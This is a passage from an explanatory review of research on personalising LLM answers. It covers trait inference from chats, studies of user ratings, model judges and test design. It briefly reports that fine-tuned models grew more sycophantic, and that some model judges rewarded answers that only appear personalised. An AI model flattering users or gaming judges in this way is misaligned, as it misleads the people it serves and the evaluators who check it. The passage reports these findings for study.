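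Personalisation made people less willing to follow the advice on the first day, by 0.34 points with conversation summaries and 0.39 with survey summaries, compared with the control group. The researchers suggest that people may dislike an assistant that seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the result for conversation summaries, because on the first day there were no earlier conversations to summarise. That assistant differed from the control only in its instructions to personalise, and the researchers mention in a footnote that these may have caused the lower willingness. Willingness then rose faster in the survey group than in the control group, but by the paper's estimates roughly half of the gap remained on the fifth day.

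In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that adapted to people's momentary states rather than their traits. 24 participants rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it used their heart rate and pupil size than when it didn't, before they knew it could use these signals. But the adaptive version also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, so the signals themselves may not have caused the difference.

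Some effects in the five-day study depended on the kind of personalisation. After the study, the survey group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group was. In an exploratory count, the rate at which people disclosed personal information rose faster among those whose assistant remembered earlier conversations, although they didn't describe their conversations as more intimate. Neither result shows that the advice was better.

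Akbulut and colleagues say they tested attributes that users reported, not ones the assistant inferred, because the instructions told the assistant to use the information without speculating further. Wrong estimates therefore probably had little to do with the lack of gains, and a system that had to guess the same traits would be unlikely to do better. The study can't separate the effect of the Big Five from that of everything else in the survey, or show whether better use of the same information would have helped. The control was also a demanding comparison, since its users could explain their situation during the conversation.

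### Learning from people's own ratings

A system can also learn directly from the answers someone has liked, without estimating traits. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. One was generic. Another had a profile of the person in its prompt, made from demographic facts and, for about half the participants, a summary of their stated preferences and earlier ratings. The researchers fine-tuned the other two on all participants' earlier ratings, and one of these also learned a separate adjustment for each person.

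| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | about 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned with individual adjustment | 31.8% | +5.8 | about 355 characters |

People were less likely to choose an answer when the prompt included their profile, probably because those answers were shorter. Errors in the profile are a less likely cause, since 92% of participants agreed, on rereading the preferences they had written two years before, that these still applied. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57. The answers written with a profile were 44 characters shorter, which predicts odds about 0.82 times those of the generic version.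 The observed figure was 0.80, so the effect of the lost length outweighed any gain in relevance.

Learning from pooled ratings added 4.3 points, and learning from each person's own ratings added only 1.5 more, so most of the improvement came from learning what people like in general. Some of what they like may not be good for them, since the fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic and people rated sycophantic answers higher. All of these ratings are therefore limited evidence that people benefited.

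### From real chats to a personalised answer

The experiments so far mostly gave models correct information about users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had people judge each step of the process, from real chats to the final answer.

**Extracting attributes.** The chats came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers treated all conversations from one internet address as one user, so people who shared a connection could be counted as the same user. They removed scripted, inactive and non-English accounts, selected 47 users, and added 30 synthetic users from three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 then listed lasting attributes that the chats stated or implied, with a confidence score for each. The researchers discarded low-confidence attributes and merged near-duplicates.

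Three annotators compared 1,983 attributes with the chats and marked each one as making sense, uncertain or not making sense. They doubted or rejected 1,225 (62%), 868 from real chats and 357 from synthetic ones. But the annotators often disagreed (their average kappa was .31), and one annotator's doubt was probably enough to include an attribute in this count. GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 attributes by the main reason for doubt.

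| Reason | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One translation request became "is learning French" |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt didn't contain or support the necessary details |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter became five years of marketing experience |
| Not a lasting attribute | 6.0% | The attribute described only the current task or document |
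| Other | 3.7% | – |

The model overgeneralised from Ruth's skipped party. The annotators could judge only whether the chats supported an attribute, not whether it was true of the user, so a doubtful attribute may still be true. Someone who asks for a French translation, for example, may well be learning French.

The share of problematic attributes was 22 percentage points higher for real chats than for synthetic ones. Synthetic users still had about 12 doubted attributes each, compared with about 18 for real users, so the researchers overstate the difference when they write in *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, Language Interaction Lab's summary of the study, that these failures barely exist in synthetic data.

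Many of the errors seem correctable. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements and had Llama revise the attributes the classifier flagged. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

**Choosing what is relevant.** The researchers next paired the real users' attributes with 41 requests from another dataset. Annotators thought about 20% of the attributes should affect the answer, while five models selected 40–60%. More than 60% of the attributes the models selected were irrelevant according to most annotators. In one case, a small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to an explanation of modes and scales in music theory. The users hadn't written these requests, so the percentages may differ for ordinary chats.

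In the last step, writing the answer, the models received only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators saw a generic and a personalised answer side by side and, for each attribute, rated their preference from 1 (strongly generic) to 5 (strongly personalised). In 54.6% of cases, the average rating was 3 or less, meaning that the personalised answer tied with the generic one or did worse. The overall average was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. Answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored just above the neutral point, while those by Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored below it.

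Wrong estimates can't explain this last result, because the annotators rated each answer on the assumption that the attribute was true. They had also agreed that the attribute was relevant, which makes clumsy use of it a stronger explanation here than in the other studies. Another possible explanation is that a relevant attribute may make little difference to how good an answer is. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have preferred different answers.

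### Human and model judges

The same five models also rated the answers, and all of them were more favourable to personalisation than the annotators.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 | 3.41 | .11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | .36 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3.49 | .18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | .31 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.02 | .38 |

In Zhang and colleagues' table, Llama has the highest correlation with people, although they write that the open models' correlations were very low. Llama also gave by far the most generous ratings, so a model can rank answers comparatively well and still greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalisation.

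The low correlations are partly due to noise in the human ratings. The three annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only .325. A similar fourth annotator's ratings would be expected to correlate with the group's average at about .44, and the best model judges are not far below that. The model judges' inflated averages are a bigger problem than their low correlations for a team that wants to know whether personalisation helps at all.

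Some judges seem to reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes, such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings (0.03 points), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them down by 0.39. *APM* (2026) tested this more directly by having a model imitate personalisation without any information about a user. A judge that also had no user profile raised the model's personalisation score from about 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10, while the model's score for overall quality fell by a fifth.

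Model judges can also miss answers that make too little use of relevant information. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), people recognised 94.4% of these answers, while the best model judge recognised 63.9%. The judges labelled 26.6% of them as too personalised. Because judges err in both directions, subtracting a constant from their scores would not make the scores reliable.

Model judges did much better in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), where one agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of 419 comparisons. The answers came from two small models before and after fine-tuning, so many pairs may have had an obvious winner. The annotators were computer science students judging answers for a given profile, not the people the profiles described.

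Predicting what the actual users think appears to be harder. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked people about research reports personalised for them, then tested whether four model judges could tell which outputs those people had disliked. None did better than always giving the more common answer. The test was deliberately difficult, pairing each disliked output with two that the same user had liked, one of them similar in style.

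Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap when GPT-4o role-played each participant. Its rankings matched the overall popularity of the four Llama versions almost perfectly, with a correlation of .99. But even after reading a person's conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

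## Deciding when to personalise and testing whether it worked

A system with an uncertain estimate of Ruth's extraversion doesn't have to act on it. It has at least five options, and the best one depends on how accurate the estimate is, how much a mistake would harm her and how much she minds being asked.

| Option | Main reason for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | The most accurate information | Takes time, and some people shade their answers |
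| Infer and act on the estimate | No effort for the user | Often worse than a generic answer at correlations of .1 to .3 |
| Infer, then confirm | Catches errors before they reach the answer | A plausible guess can sway the user |
| Act weakly on the estimate | Mistakes stay small | So do the gains |
| Give the generic answer | No estimation error | Serves people with unusual tastes badly |

In the earlier example of Ruth's birthday, a match saved one message, a mismatch added two, and acting on the label added 0.2 messages on average. Suppose the assistant instead asks whether she would like a party or something quieter. If dealing with the question takes her as much effort as half a message, and the answer she then gets suits her 95% of the time, asking saves her an average of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.35 messages. That makes asking better than either acting on the label or giving the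 generic answer. If the question takes as much effort as a whole message, the result is −0.15 and the generic answer is better.

*Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, proposes letting users set an "asking budget" or say when the assistant should not interrupt. The assistant might ask only when the consequences are substantial, and otherwise choose the option that is easiest to reverse, such as suggesting a quiet dinner rather than paying a restaurant deposit. Some users have no fixed preference, so asking them more questions won't make the prediction more stable.

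### A one-minute questionnaire or a year of chats

The ten-item TIPI questionnaire takes about a minute. In the paper that introduced it, Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann's *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* (2003), 180 students took it twice, six weeks apart. Their two sets of scores correlated at .62 to .77, depending on the trait, and at .72 on average. *Short Scales for the Assessment of Personality Traits* (Nunes, Limpo and colleagues, 2018) found correlations of .71 to .90 over four weeks for a Portuguese version. For the BFI-10, *Teacher Personality Predicts Emotional Well-Being and Academic Achievement in Students* cites correlations of .65 to .87 over six to eight weeks, higher than those for college students in *Who feels like they belong?*.

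When two measurements correlate at .72, about 76% of people fall on the same side of the average both times. Estimates from posts or everyday chats, with a correlation of .3, place about 60% of people on the correct side.

That comparison favours the questionnaire, because a retest compares it with itself. Comparing each method with a longer questionnaire is fairer. The TIPI's correlation with a 44-item questionnaire averaged .77 in Gosling and colleagues' sample, while GPT-4's estimates correlated at about .44 with a 60-item one when it steered the chat towards personality. If people flatter themselves on both questionnaires, that raises the TIPI's correlation, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Gosling and colleagues also had 59 students rate a stranger after 15 minutes of getting acquainted. Their ratings on the 44-item questionnaire correlated at .35 with the strangers' own,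 slightly higher than the correlation for GPT-4's estimates from Facebook posts.

Even one question per trait may be enough for some products. A five-item version correlated with the 44-item questionnaire at .65 on average and .80 for extraversion. The wording matters, though. When people in a pilot study rated themselves on the single word "Conscientious", the correlation was only .22, apparently because many of them weren't sure what the word meant. An item that began "Dependable, organized" and listed further adjectives reached .65.

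How honestly people answer depends on how their answers will be used. Ruth has little reason to mislead her own assistant, since false answers would make its advice worse, but a job applicant has a strong incentive to claim to be conscientious. Old chats are harder to fake because people wrote them for other purposes. For the same reason, people may object to a company mining those chats for personality traits.

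Neither method helps much if the trait is only weakly related to what the person wants. If the trait and the preference correlate at .2, even a questionnaire that correlates at .77 with the trait could remove at most 2.4% of the loss in the earlier model. When a product depends on one specific piece of information about the user, it is usually better to ask for it directly.

### Which questions to ask

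In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a system could learn about a new user's preferences from five questions. Each task had 15 possible preferences, such as humour or formal definitions, and a typical simulated user cared about only two to four. Their system learned from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then chose each question according to how much the reply would reveal about the rest of the new user's profile.

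A language model scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is the generic answer and 100 is an answer written with the user's true profile. Across four sets of tasks, the system's answers scored 77 to 87. Answers based on the population's average preferences, without asking the user anything, scored 72 to 82. Those from a small Llama model that had only a prompt to guide its questions scored 18 to 31.

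The abstract compares the system's average score of 80.8 with 68.5 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The population average, at 75.5, is harder to beat, so asking five well-chosen questions added only about five points over asking none. A builder should therefore work out what most users want before designing an interview. Choosing the questions well also mattered less than learning how preferences are linked, since it saved only about one question compared with asking at random. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users would reply less consistently than simulated ones.

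Users can confirm a guess with less effort than it takes to answer several questions, but a stated guess can sway them, as it did in the study of values inferred from chats. An assistant will therefore learn more by asking "Do you prefer parties or quiet dinners?" than by asking "You prefer quiet dinners, don't you?"

### Models that act on doubtful preferences

A system can record that a preference is uncertain and still act as though it were certain. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. In their simulated conversations, a preference could be established (stated and never contradicted), uncertain, or revised by later evidence. The assistant could act on the preference, ask for more information, confirm it, hedge between options or change course.

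The researchers first had people choose between replies in 500 dialogues. When a preference was established, people chose the reply that acted on it 90% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so 8.5% of the time, and most of their other choices were split about evenly between replies that asked, confirmed or hedged. The researchers used these choices to define which strategies were acceptable in each case, then had the models write their own replies.

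| State of the preference | Acceptable strategy when writing | Acceptable reply when choosing from four | Random choice among the five strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 83.1% | 90.3% | 20% |
| Uncertain | 36.9% | 82.4% | 60% |
| Revised | 47.9% | 83.5% | 80% |

The models' own replies were 46 points worse for uncertain preferences than for established ones, and 35 points worse for revised ones. The number of acceptable strategies (one, three and four) determines the last column. A system that picked a strategy at random would have beaten the models on both uncertain and revised preferences, because the models mostly kept acting on the old preference.

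They recognised a suitable reply more than 80% of the time when given four options, two of which were acceptable. Prompting didn't close the gap. Worked examples raised performance by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 for established ones, and supplying a structured history of the user's preferences made almost no difference. However, when the researchers specified the correct strategy for a particular reply, the models followed it on 95% of turns. A builder could therefore have separate software track the state of each preference and tell the model whether to act, ask or hedge.

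Training also helped. Dey and colleagues trained four small open models with a reward that tied the strategy represented inside the model to people's choices. The share of acceptable strategies rose to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The study used synthetic users and their expressed preferences, not inferred traits. Under its definitions, a trait inferred from ambiguous behaviour would count as uncertain, the category where the models did worst.

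### Profiles that wait for more evidence

Another approach is to keep doubtful conclusions out of the profile. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, give the example of a fantasy fan who rates a fantasy drawing guide 3 out of 5. The fan may be tiring of fantasy or may just dislike drawing guides. Their November system stores both explanations in a buffer and never passes that buffer to the answering model. It also keeps a rulebook for each user that sets how much evidence a conclusion needs before entering the profile.

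The tests used real book ratings, film tags and questions from online communities. Each column of the table compares the system with the best competing method that had the same limit on profile length.

| Task | All predictions: system / best rival | After ambiguous behaviour: system / best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Book ratings, average error (lower is better) | 0.580 / 0.594 | 0.687 / 0.741 |
| Film tags, accuracy | 53.1% / 50.6% | 49.7% / 46.5% |
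| Community questions, score from 0 to 1 | .416 / .402 | .423 / .402 |

The gains are modest overall and larger after ambiguous behaviour, as expected if the buffer works as intended. On the film task, a plain notepad of the same size produced about half the gain that the buffer and rulebook did, so some of the improvement comes from extra memory. Between 64% and 79% of the stored readings were still in the buffer at the end, so a product would need a rule for deleting them.

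On the community questions, ten of the eleven rival methods of using a person's history scored worse than using no personal information, which is a reason to include a generic answer in every test. A language model scored the answers to these questions, and Kim and colleagues didn't run a user study.

### Users as distributions

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026) builds uncertainty into a reward model, which predicts how much someone will like an answer. The method represents each user as a distribution with a centre and a spread instead of a single point. The spread is wide for someone with few past choices or inconsistent tastes, and the model's predictions become less confident when the user's tastes conflict.

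On PRISM, a collection of real people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method predicted the preferred answer 61.8% of the time. The best competing method scored 60.8%, and a model with no personalisation scored 60.1%. The method's advantage over the non-personalised model was larger on PersonalLLM, a synthetic dataset. For users with very diverse tastes in that dataset, it scored 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for the non-personalised model.

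The more useful improvement on PRISM was in calibration error, which was 68% lower than the non-personalised model's (.027 compared with .084). If a well-calibrated system predicts a 52% chance that Ruth will prefer the personalised answer, it can give her the generic one. On a dataset of text summaries, however, calibration improved when each user had 100 training comparisons but became slightly worse with 150. Lee and colleagues compared calibration only with the non-personalised model, not with other personalised ones.

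### Which inferences users accept

A correct inference can still be unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (May 2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. The participants rated 215 inferences about their identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. They had chosen about half of these, and the software added the ones it classified as most sensitive.

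Participants were mostly curious rather than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences they found both intrusive and surprising. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but thought about one in seven of those were not worth the system having.

Some participants objected to the kinds of error described in earlier sections. One had pasted in a job description, and the software took a detail from it as a fact about them. Another complained, "I only asked you one time," after the software treated a single request as a habit.

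Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company would use it to improve later conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. People were more comfortable with the company using inferences about their interests (4.17) than about their relationships (3.11).

The participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use true but private ones, and let temporary ones expire. They relied on seeing the messages behind an inference to decide what to do about it. Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting users accept or reject each new inference before the system uses it, but acknowledge that constant approval requests would burden users. A product could ask only about inferences that would noticeably change an answer.

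The sample was small, American and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' software rather than ChatGPT's own memory. The results are better evidence of what kinds of objections people have than of how common each one is.

### A test with five arms

Once a system is working, its builder needs to know whether personalisation improves the answers and, if it doesn't, why. One experiment can address both questions by giving the same people five kinds of answer:

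1. **Generic:** the model receives no profile.
2. **Own score:** it receives the person's questionnaire score.
3. **Estimate:** it receives the score that the system inferred.
4. **Stranger's score:** it receives the questionnaire score of another user, chosen at random.
5. **Average:** it receives the population's average score.

The last four prompts should have identical wording apart from the score. Participants should ask their own questions and rate the answers, shown in random order, without knowing which prompt produced each one. People may rate flattering answers more highly, so the test should also record a practical measure, such as how many follow-up messages they need.

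| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Average minus generic | The effect of adding a profile that contains nothing individual |
| Own score minus stranger's score | Whether it matters that the score belongs to this person |
| Own score minus average | How much an accurate score adds with this answering model |
| Own score minus estimate | The cost of estimation error |
| Estimate minus average | What the estimate adds to knowing the typical user |
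| Estimate minus generic | Whether users are better off with the system as built |

Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Bose and colleagues compared a generic answer, the population average and the true profile, but with simulated users. Caffier and colleagues' charity experiment used real people and compared the right profile, the wrong profile and no profile, but it didn't include an estimated profile.

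### Adding noise on purpose

The five arms test one level of estimation error. To find out how accurate an estimate needs to be, the builder can add further arms that make the questionnaire scores worse by a known amount. With scores in standard deviations from the mean, the formula is

noisy score = r × own score + √(1 − r²) × random draw

where the random draws have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The noisy scores then correlate with the real ones at r and have the same spread. Ruth's 5.0 is 0.43 SD above the mean of 4.4. With r = 0.3 and a random draw of −1.2, her noisy score is 0.3 × 0.43 − 0.95 × 1.2 = −1.0, or about 3.0 on the seven-point scale. Levels of .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9 would trace a dose-response curve, which shows how the ratings change as the error grows.

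If the answering model responds in proportion to the scores, the loss model predicts a straight line from the stranger's score, which is equivalent to r = 0, to the person's own score, where r = 1.

Suppose users rate the answers from 1 to 7, with these invented averages:

| Arm | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generic | 5.00 |
| Own score | 5.30 |
| Estimate (correlation of .3 with the questionnaire) | 4.95 |
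| Stranger's score | 4.80 |
| Average | 5.02 |

The trait matters here, because answers based on a person's own score are 0.50 points better than answers based on a stranger's. Simply having a profile in the prompt makes almost no difference (0.02). But answers based on the estimated score are slightly worse than generic ones.

The predicted line is 4.80 + 0.50 × r, which reaches the generic rating of 5.00 at r = 0.4. At r = 0.3 it gives 4.95, the same as the estimate scored, so random error of that size is enough to explain the poor result. If the estimate had scored 4.80, the builder should look for something worse than random error, such as a bias that shifts everyone's score. If the measured ratings don't follow a straight line, the builder should read the threshold from the measured curve.

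On these figures, the best possible shrinkage of the estimates would raise the rating of answers personalised with them to about 5.05, only 0.05 above the generic answer. A one-minute questionnaire would give a gain of 0.30 over the generic answer.

### How many people the test needs

Each participant rates every arm, so the sample size depends on how much the difference between two arms varies from person to person. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of people is

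7.85 × (SD of the differences / difference to detect)²

If the SD is 1.5 points, detecting the 0.50-point difference between a person's own score and a stranger's would take about 71 people. Detecting the 0.30-point difference between own score and generic would take about 200, and a 0.05-point difference about 7,100. Having each person rate several answers per arm reduces the number needed, because some of the variation comes from individual questions. If the builder tests several comparisons and uses a stricter 1% threshold for each, they would need about one and a half times as many people.

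A team with 200 participants could therefore learn whether the trait is worth knowing, but not whether a shrunken estimate is slightly better than no estimate. If an improvement is so small that detecting it would take thousands of ratings, the builder may reasonably decide that it doesn't justify keeping a psychological profile of every user.

### Warning signs

If a stranger's profile works as well as the user's own, any gain over the generic answer must come from something other than knowing the user, such as longer or warmer replies. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test, swapping each user's rulebook for another user's, and performance fell on all five measures. Some of the drop may have come from a mismatch between the new rulebook and the rest of the user's stored information. A stricter test uses the profile of a stranger of the same age and gender. If the user's own profile no longer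 does better, the system may have learned only what is typical of the user's group.

If personalised answers score better with model judges but not with users, that isn't a reason to release the system. All the model judges in Zhang and colleagues' study favoured personalised answers more than people did.

If the errors fall mainly on one group, an average improvement of 0.10 points could mean that three quarters of users gain 0.30 and the rest lose 0.50. The builder should therefore compare the test arms separately by age, gender and language, and for people with unusually high or low trait scores. Detecting a difference in benefit between two equal groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size, so a small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that the system works equally well for both.
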